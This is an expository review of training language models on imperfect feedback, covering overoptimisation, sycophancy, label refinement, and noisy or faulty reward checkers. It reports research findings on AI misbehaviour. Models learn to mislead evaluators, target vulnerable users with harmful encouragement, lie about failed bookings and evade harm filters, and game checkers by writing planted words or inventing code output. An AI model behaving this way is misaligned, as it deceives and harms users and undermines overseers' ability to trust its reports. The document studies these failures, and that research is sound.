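People may make smaller mistakes as they get used to a task. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) ask how much this helps. In each round $t$, a learner offers two options, $a$ and $a'$, and a person prefers the first with probability

$$\sigma\big(\mu(a)-\mu(a')+c_t\big),\qquad |c_t|\le C\,t^{\rho-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is an option's true value and $c_t$ is the person's error in judging the difference. The constant $C$ sets the size of the errors, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly they fade. If $\rho=1$, they need not fade.

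*Regret* adds up, over all $T$ rounds, how far the offered options fall short of the best one. For a fixed number of features per option, Cheng, Yao and colleagues prove that worst-case regret grows at least as fast as

$$\max\{\sqrt T,\;T^{\rho}\}$$

even if the learner knows $\rho$. They also give an algorithm that matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The $\sqrt T$ term remains even without misjudgements, because the choices are still partly random.

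For $T=10{,}000$, both terms are 100 at $\rho=0.5$, but the second term is about 1,585 at $\rho=0.8$. Ignoring constants, the average loss per round is 0.01 and 0.16, respectively. Halving that average takes four times as many rounds at $\rho=0.5$ and 32 times as many at $\rho=0.8$.

A teacher who improves is therefore better than one who does not, but slow improvement still leaves a large loss. The teacher's errors must shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt t$, or a hundredfold over 10,000 rounds, to keep them from dominating. Practice beforehand helps little if the teacher improves slowly. At $\rho=0.8$, a thousand practice comparisons would reduce the total error allowed over the next 10,000 by only about 8%, because much of that error comes late.

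The learner also seems to gain nothing from knowing that the errors fade, because the bound has the same order as earlier ones for an adversary who can introduce the same total error at any time. Cheng, Yao and colleagues call this a hint rather than a proof, because the earlier results concern different kinds of options and errors. The loss is large because an error of a given size can hide a difference of about the same size between two options, and the learner may lose that difference in every round.

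The theory describes separate choices among options with a single best point, not a robot learning a long task. The lower bound uses the most damaging errors possible. The theory also assumes that people improve over time. If a rater tires and makes larger mistakes as the session goes on, only $\rho=1$ applies, and the bound on average loss does not shrink, however long training lasts.

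## Language models trained on fresh judgements that are unreliable

When a language model trains on its own new answers, a reward model or another language model usually scores them. Answers that this judge overrates are overrepresented among the highest scores, so training reinforces the judge's errors along with the good answers.

### Why the highest scores are inflated

The simplest way to use a judge is *best-of-n* selection, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A noisy judge adds a random error to each score, also with a standard deviation of 1. A gullible judge scores ordinary answers accurately, but one answer in a hundred contains a trick, such as an invented quotation, and gets a 5 although its true quality is −3.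 The table shows averages for the answer the developer keeps.

| Candidates | Noisy judge: score | Noisy judge: true quality | Gullible judge: score | Gullible judge: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | −3.00 |

With ten candidates, the two judges are equally useful. With a hundred, an answer containing the trick has a 63% chance of appearing and winning. The gullible judge is wrong about only 1% of answers, and its scores don't reveal these errors because they keep rising.

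Half of the noisy judge's winning score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent, bell-shaped errors. When quality and error both average zero, an answer with score $s$ has an expected true quality of

$$s\cdot\frac{V_{\text{quality}}}{V_{\text{quality}}+V_{\text{error}}}$$

where each $V$ is a variance. If the errors had nine times the variance of the quality, only a tenth of the score would be real. True quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly. When true quality falls, the judge must have errors of some other kind, such as the trick or rare but enormous random errors.

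Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same problem. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal policy weights an answer with score $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when

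$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{answer agrees}\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{answer does not agree}\big]$$

The exponential grows so fast that a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the user's mistake. These answers score 1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while the corrections average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Training with a strong penalty ($\beta=4$) reduces agreement slightly, to 29%, but training with a weak one ($\beta=0.5$) raises it to 56%. A developer who tested only the strong penalty would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

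If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has almost no agreeing answers to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues trace the scores' bias towards agreement to people who favour agreeing answers when they compare responses.

### How far to optimise

*Overoptimisation* means training so hard against a judge that the true score falls. Gao and colleagues measured it without paying people to judge answers, by treating a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true standard. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

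In both cases the true score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves follow

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ mainly describes the early gains and $b$ the later decline, and their values differ between methods. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

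Every label in this experiment was correct by the chosen standard, because it marked as better whichever answer the large reward model scored higher. The smaller reward models made errors because they generalised imperfectly from a limited number of examples. Human raters' mistakes would add to these errors.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

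The formula also suggests that if developers divide the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons for each, the final true score might rise by $b\,d\log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. It also assumes that the new comparisons are as accurate as the old ones.

More data allow more optimisation, but not much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simple model the improvement in true score is at most

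$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $p$ the share of answers that suit a given prompt, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true quality. The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about any others. The best a learner can do is find the best of those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with their number, as in the table above. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The bound suggests letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$, so doubling the data justifies an increase in $K$ of only about 0.7.

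Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as judges. The peak true score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest judge, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the sharply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The pattern persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, which suggests that more data can still help at that error rate. The noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it fell mostly on close calls and contained no misleading pattern for the judge to learn.

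Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning fitted these methods well, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Unreliable demonstrations and unreliable comparisons

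On hard tasks, the demonstrations and comparisons used to train a model may both contain mistakes. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied this case by using small language models to supervise larger ones.

A small model trained on correct solutions to half of a task's questions wrote demonstrations for the other half. The judge was a classifier built from the same small model and trained to tell correct solutions from poorer attempts. A larger model was then fine-tuned on the flawed demonstrations and went through several rounds of DPO. In each round it wrote new answers, the judge compared them in pairs, and DPO used the 15% of verdicts in which the judge was most confident. After one round on mathematics problems, accuracy was 36% with this confidence filter and 32% without it.

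The experiments covered four settings:

- school mathematics problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model teaching a 7-billion one
- the same problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model teaching a 70-billion one
- database queries, with a 2-billion-parameter model teaching a 70-billion one
- following instructions while refusing unsafe ones, with a 2-billion-parameter model teaching a 7-billion one.

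In all four, fine-tuning alone made the larger model better than its teacher, an example of weak-to-strong generalization. It was still far worse than the same model fine-tuned on correct demonstrations, but DPO closed little or none of that gap and sometimes made the model worse.

To find out whether flawed demonstrations or unreliable comparisons had stopped DPO from working, Ye and colleagues replaced the judge on the mathematics task with a perfect one that knew the correct answers. DPO then improved the model even though it had started from flawed demonstrations. The improvement was larger when they also removed the incorrect demonstrations before fine-tuning. The flawed demonstrations therefore limited DPO's gains, but the unreliable comparisons were the main reason it had not worked.

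### The bind over the KL penalty

With a perfect judge, a weaker KL penalty gave better results because the model could move further from its flawed starting point. With the unreliable judge, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation, and accuracy fell below its starting level. Only a narrow range of fairly strong penalties gave any improvement. A judge that was perfect half the time gave results in between.

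The formula for the ideal policy shows why no setting of the penalty weight $\beta$ solves the problem. Suppose a fine-tuned model solves one type of problem by the right method only 20% of the time, and the judge scores the right method 1 point higher than the wrong one. Training raises that share to only 26% with $\beta=3$, but to 88% with $\beta=0.3$. However, the weaker penalty also strengthens the effect of the judge's errors. If the judge prefers the wrong method by 1 point on another type of problem, where the model used the right method 80% of the time, training with $\beta=0.3$ would lower that share to about 12%.

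### Repairing the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead of training on them directly. Their method, *iterative label refinement*, repeats these steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it was not trained on.
3. Ask the judge whether each new answer is better than the existing demonstration.
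4. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset, starting with the judge's most confident verdicts.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the revised dataset.

The split prevents a model from repeating memorised mistakes on the same questions. Starting each round from the original model keeps errors from carrying over from the previous round's model. No KL penalty ties the model to its previous version, so it can also change a great deal in a single round.

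An unreliable judge can still improve the dataset. Suppose 80 new answers would each correct a mistake and another 80 would each introduce one. A judge who is right 70% of the time accepts 56 of the corrections and 24 of the new mistakes, for a net gain of 32 correct demonstrations. Ye and colleagues note that accuracy should rise as long as the judge is right more than half the time. That holds if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones. If only 40 would correct a mistake and 120 would introduce one, the same judge would accept 28 corrections and 36 mistakes, for a net loss of 8 correct demonstrations.

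The table shows percentage accuracy on the mathematics problems, with the 2-billion-parameter model as teacher and the 7-billion-parameter model as student. It includes two of the DPO variants designed to handle wrong labels.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO with soft labels | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Robust DPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
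| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Label refinement also beat DPO modestly in the other three settings. Across all rounds and both methods, accuracy ranged from roughly 66% to 72% for the 70-billion-parameter model on mathematics and from 36% to 44% on database queries. On instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge, the models' answers beat reference answers roughly 59% to 67% of the time.

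Robust DPO, which corrects for randomly flipped preference labels, did no better than plain DPO here. Ye and colleagues describe the small models' errors as systematic. A small model that misunderstands a type of problem may write wrong demonstrations for it and prefer wrong answers to it.

The judge's verdicts were necessary despite their errors. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of demonstrations without using the judge's verdicts, performance got worse in all four settings. They also added parts of the new method to DPO, such as comparing the model's answers with the original demonstrations. After four rounds, these versions were still 3 to 4 points behind label refinement. Label refinement's advantage seems to come from changing the demonstrations and retraining, though a judge with a consistent bias could fill the dataset with answers it overrates.

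In a further test, paid human workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and a later comparison replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model, label refinement improved performance more than DPO. DPO improved quickly and then stalled with a weak KL penalty, and improved slowly with a strong one.

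The workers' comparisons were probably fairly good, because the results most resembled the simulations with flawed demonstrations and reliable comparisons. The comparison of methods was somewhat unfair to DPO. Ye and colleagues collected judgements only on answers from the version with $\beta=0.1$ and reused them for versions with other penalties, so in the second round most versions were not trained on judgements of their own answers.

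All of these experiments used DPO or close variants of it. Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model might respond differently to the same errors, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

### When fresh answers help

Online training can still be a good choice when the judge is imperfect. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that training on a model's own new answers worked better than training on recorded answers, even though both started from the same comparisons.

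The experiments used four public datasets on summarising, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled the recorded comparisons and also supplied the true score. The offline method trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method used them to train a judge with 770 million parameters, which then compared new pairs of answers as the policy produced them. Both methods used IPO, a loss related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the better and worse answers.

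At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger on the summarising and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so tuning does not explain the gap.

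The judge agreed with the larger model on about 70% to 90% of its training pairs, and its accuracy on the policy's new answers fell as the policy moved away from the recorded data. Both methods eventually overoptimised. The judge also tended to favour an answer because of its position in the pair, which online training could easily exploit, so Tang and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders.

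Tang and colleagues tested whether the online method succeeds because it trains on more varied answers. They saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them in random order. Although this policy was trained on the same answers and labels, it did little better than the ordinary offline policy on most of the datasets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that feedback works best on answers the model is likely to give at that point in its training. Recorded answers from a much better policy did not help much either, while datasets that included answers from the starting model worked better.

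Offline policies picked the preferred of two recorded answers 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies did no better than chance. Yet the offline policies wrote worse answers. Accuracy on fixed comparisons is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a trained model's answers.

These results are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, who also used fresh answers in their version of DPO. Training on fresh answers helps a model learn from its judge but does not correct the judge's errors. Tang and colleagues trained their judge on labels that matched the true score by construction, so any bias the 11-billion-parameter model had learned from people counted as correct. Ye and colleagues mostly measured performance with answer keys or by running code, which exposed the errors their judge shared with the demonstrations.

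### Training on users' reactions

Human approval can also differ from correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answer was wrong. When models were rewarded for correct answers or for passing software tests, correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, people said they were unsure more often because many of the explanations were unconvincing.

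Companies can also collect feedback directly from users, who mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is cheap and reflects what users like, but a model can often infer things about the person it is talking to and adapt its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test what training on such feedback could do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters talked with other language models, which played the users and rated the conversations, and was then trained on the ratings.

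The conversations included requests for emotional support, help with bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. When all the simulated users gave easily influenced ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when the user seemed to want it. When a technical error made a booking fail, the model told the user the booking had succeeded, because the user could not see the error and gave better ratings for good news.

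Williams and colleagues then made only some of the emotional-support users easy to influence. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement while treating the others appropriately. If vulnerable users reward only encouragement and the others reward only honest advice, a model that gives everyone honest advice would get approval 98% of the time, but one that can tell the groups apart would get it every time. If 2% of ratings were instead wrong at random, the model would have no such pattern to learn and the damage would be negligible.

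Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more. On the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from booking in ways that were harder for the filter to detect, such as questioning their choice of destination.

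Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the test scores matched those of the original model. The added safety examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so using them could make a dangerous model look safer.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not test real users. They acknowledge that some of their scenarios were unrealistic. Their descriptions of vulnerable users often stated that the person was gullible, but the targeting persisted when they removed such statements. The experiments show that a model can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users whose ratings reward harm, but they do not measure how common such users are.

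### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

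The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including new ways of using memory and more recent data, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish measurements of each change's separate effect, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

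OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the company judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so if users reward flattery, the trial can repeat the error in the training signal. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It later called that decision wrong and added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

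Shapira and colleagues suggest changing the reward as well. They calculate the smallest change to the trained policy that prevents agreement with false beliefs from becoming more common than in the starting model. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with false beliefs. In their experiments, reward models often scored such answers higher, and optimisation changed behaviour in every configuration tested. The remedy requires a reliable way to recognise this agreement, and a model trained against a faulty detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

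## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys and faulty checkers

It is hard to say how far training on users' ratings moved GPT-4o from its developers' intentions, because there is no answer key for conversations. For mathematics and programming problems, a program can compare a model's final answer with a key that people wrote, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Developers use the result as the reward in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. This form of online feedback lets researchers corrupt the rewards in a known way, train a model on them, and still measure its true score with the original key or tests.

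Checkers also make mistakes that no one introduced on purpose. They may reject a correct answer, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2, or accept a program that fails only on cases the tests leave out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) covers 58 studies of such errors. Checkers that apply fixed rules to mathematics answers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average. Language models used as checkers tend instead to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

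### Scoring answers against each other

Most of these studies use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its *group-relative advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and the checker accepts one. The accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others −0.6, so training makes the first more likely and the rest less likely. If the checker accepts all four, or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

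### How random errors scale the signal

Let the checker accept a correct answer with probability $t$, its true-positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability $f$, its false-positive rate. If a share $c$ of the model's answers are correct, the average reward is $f+(t-f)c$. Subtracting this from what each kind of answer can expect to earn gives

$$\text{correct: } t-f-(t-f)c=J(1-c),\qquad \text{wrong: } -(t-f)c=-Jc,\qquad J=t-f$$

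A perfect checker has $J=1$. Random errors multiply the gap between the expected reward for a correct or wrong answer and the average reward by $J$. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. If a quarter of the answers are correct, a correct answer then gets 0.45 more than average instead of 0.75, and a wrong one gets 0.15 less instead of 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of these gaps but not their signs. When rewards flip at random with probability $e$, $J$ equals $1-2e$, the same factor that appears in the corrected loss for flipped preference labels.

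Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about the whole course of training. In the simplest version of their model, the share $p$ of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, however small, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise affects only how long that takes. At $J=0$ training has no direction. Below zero, wrong answers take over. A KL penalty changes the prediction, because the share of wrong answers then settles at a level that depends on $J$, and noise lowers the final accuracy as well.

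To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems, with no KL penalty, and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
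| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was surprisingly complete for a checker that was only slightly misleading, and part of it may have another cause. Rad and colleagues note that a failing model can start writing answers that exceed the length limit, which then get no reward even if they would have been correct. The noisy runs with positive $J$ were all still improving but had not caught up with the clean run when training stopped after two passes through the problems. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about direction better than the prediction that every run with positive $J$ eventually reaches the same performance.

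False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$, possibly because of the division by the standard deviation. Suppose 13% of programs are correct. If the checker accepts only 30% of those and none of the wrong ones, rewards are rare and their standard deviation is about 0.19. If it accepts every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones, the standard deviation is about 0.44. After the division, the signal is more than twice as strong in the first case as in the second.

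### Learning with 40% of rewards reversed

The best-known evidence of robustness comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), by Lv, Xie and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using PPO with no KL penalty. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward of every answer, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, training failed. These results fit the theory, since $J$ is 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%.

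The low starting point makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. The same model scored 41.6% before any training in another study that used a different prompt. More than half of the gain may therefore have come from learning to give answers in the format the checker required, which a model can learn even from very poor rewards.

Lv, Xie and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning that is still worth rewarding. They tried a reward that ignored the answer and counted stock phrases such as "First I need to". This helped at first, and accuracy peaked at 70.21%, but the reward was exploitable. Accuracy then fell because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer.

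Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

### Wrong labels that were right

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels chosen because they were wrong. They had the model answer each training question many times, took its most common answer as the label, and kept only the questions where that answer was incorrect. Training on these labels raised MATH-500 accuracy by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct labels. Rewards decided by a coin toss raised it by 21.4 points.

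Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the label was the key's answer written differently. They then checked the whole set using language models, a symbolic comparison program and manual review of samples, and removed 16.4% of the labels.

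They then trained the same model on the labels that remained. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. The average drop grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

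Zhu and Kang call the earlier claims of robustness invalid, but that is too strong for the claims about flipped rewards. In their tests, a model trained with half the labels wrong lost slightly more than 3 points on MATH-500. Lv, Xie and colleagues had measured a loss of 3.8 points with 40% of rewards reversed. The losses at these rates are similar, and the researchers disagree mainly about whether they matter.

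Random flips favour no particular answer, so flips on different questions tend to cancel, but a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. These wrong keys also came from the model's own mistakes, so it already gave those answers often. During training, it earned about two and a half times as much reward on wrong labels as on correct ones. Training made it more confident in errors it was already making. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

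Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. BIRD is a collection of questions paired with database queries that people wrote to answer them. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 sampled pairs. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original queries than on the corrected ones. A method designed for noisy rewards gave no consistent improvement. It had also failed on the mathematics labels, even when given the true error rate, presumably because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every question.

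### Why a coin toss can improve a model

A random reward carries no information, and its average advantage is zero for every answer, so it does not by itself explain a gain of 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability.

Suppose the limit stops a token's probability from rising or falling by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can only rise by 11% before it reaches 1, so the limit never blocks its increases, only its large decreases. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the limit blocks large changes in both directions. Under random rewards, common choices therefore tend to become more common. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were correct far more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the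 share of answers containing code above 90%. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, accuracy went up in some runs and down in others.

The gains may instead come from memorisation. A study cited by Gupta and Joshi found that the same model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise traces the gains in Qwen2.5 models to memorised shortcuts. Shao and colleagues' weak and random rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems postdate the models' training data. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on training data that it describes as free of overlap, and finds that the limit on updates mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

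Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models in Shao and colleagues' experiments. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has since made them work by replacing the training questions with strings of random tokens, keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and assigning rewards by coin toss. A version of OLMo 2 went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems, and Qwen and Llama models showed similar patterns. A random string has no answer to memorise, so the instruction must have brought out an ability the model already had.

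Gains of this kind measure how badly the starting model was using its abilities. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with better prompting, which requires no training. A study of faulty rewards also needs a comparison with random rewards, as in offline reinforcement learning.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly compared kinds of error. The models learned to add and subtract long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate endless such problems and check them perfectly, so the researchers could add one error at a time to the checker. For some errors, the checker accepted any answer that contained a planted word, right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved on the first attempt.

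| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
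| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model still had not recovered from the delay after 500 steps. Systematic rejections did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected everything written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned arithmetic. OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them. However, a model cannot learn a type of problem if the checker rejects every answer to it.

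Systematic false acceptances were far worse. A checker that tolerated answers within a margin of the correct one was accepting nearly everything by about step 50. All the answers to a question then earned the same reward, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. The two planted words, "Certainly" and "python", had different effects because they led to different behaviour. A model that starts with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, but models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

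Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the pattern, and $A^*$ is the advantage each answer would have under a perfect checker. Suppose two of four answers are correct, with an advantage of +1 each, and two are wrong, with −1 each. A pattern in both correct answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.33, while a pattern in both wrong answers and one correct answer has −0.33.

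In one experiment, 51 OLMo models were each trained with a different three-word phrase as the planted error. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they became more common as the model learned to answer correctly. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were frequent at first and faded away if they were rare. Two phrases with almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, appeared in 12.8% and 5.9% of the first answers. Accuracy ended at 2% with the more frequent phrase and 89% with the other.

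The outcome seems to depend on whether the model finds the trigger before it learns to solve most of the problems. While the model solves a fifth of them, an answer that the checker always accepts earns much more than average. Once it solves nine-tenths, the same answer earns hardly anything extra. A trigger that the model discovers late, or that works only half the time, may therefore never earn enough extra reward for the model to learn it. When the checker accepted the word "python" 80% of the time, training suffered a long delay instead of a collapse, and at 50% the models ignored the word.

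The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Training collapsed completely in some runs where the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another test, the researchers changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only above or only below the correct answer. This checker made fewer errors, but the models did worse, apparently because they learned to aim too high or too low.

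Whether a behaviour helps also depends on the learner. Writing unexecuted Python ruined these two models, but Shao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding the same behaviour, because that model was good at it. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python", so the planted error had no effect on its training.

Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The same three outcomes appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, though the task was still simple arithmetic with errors that the researchers had designed.

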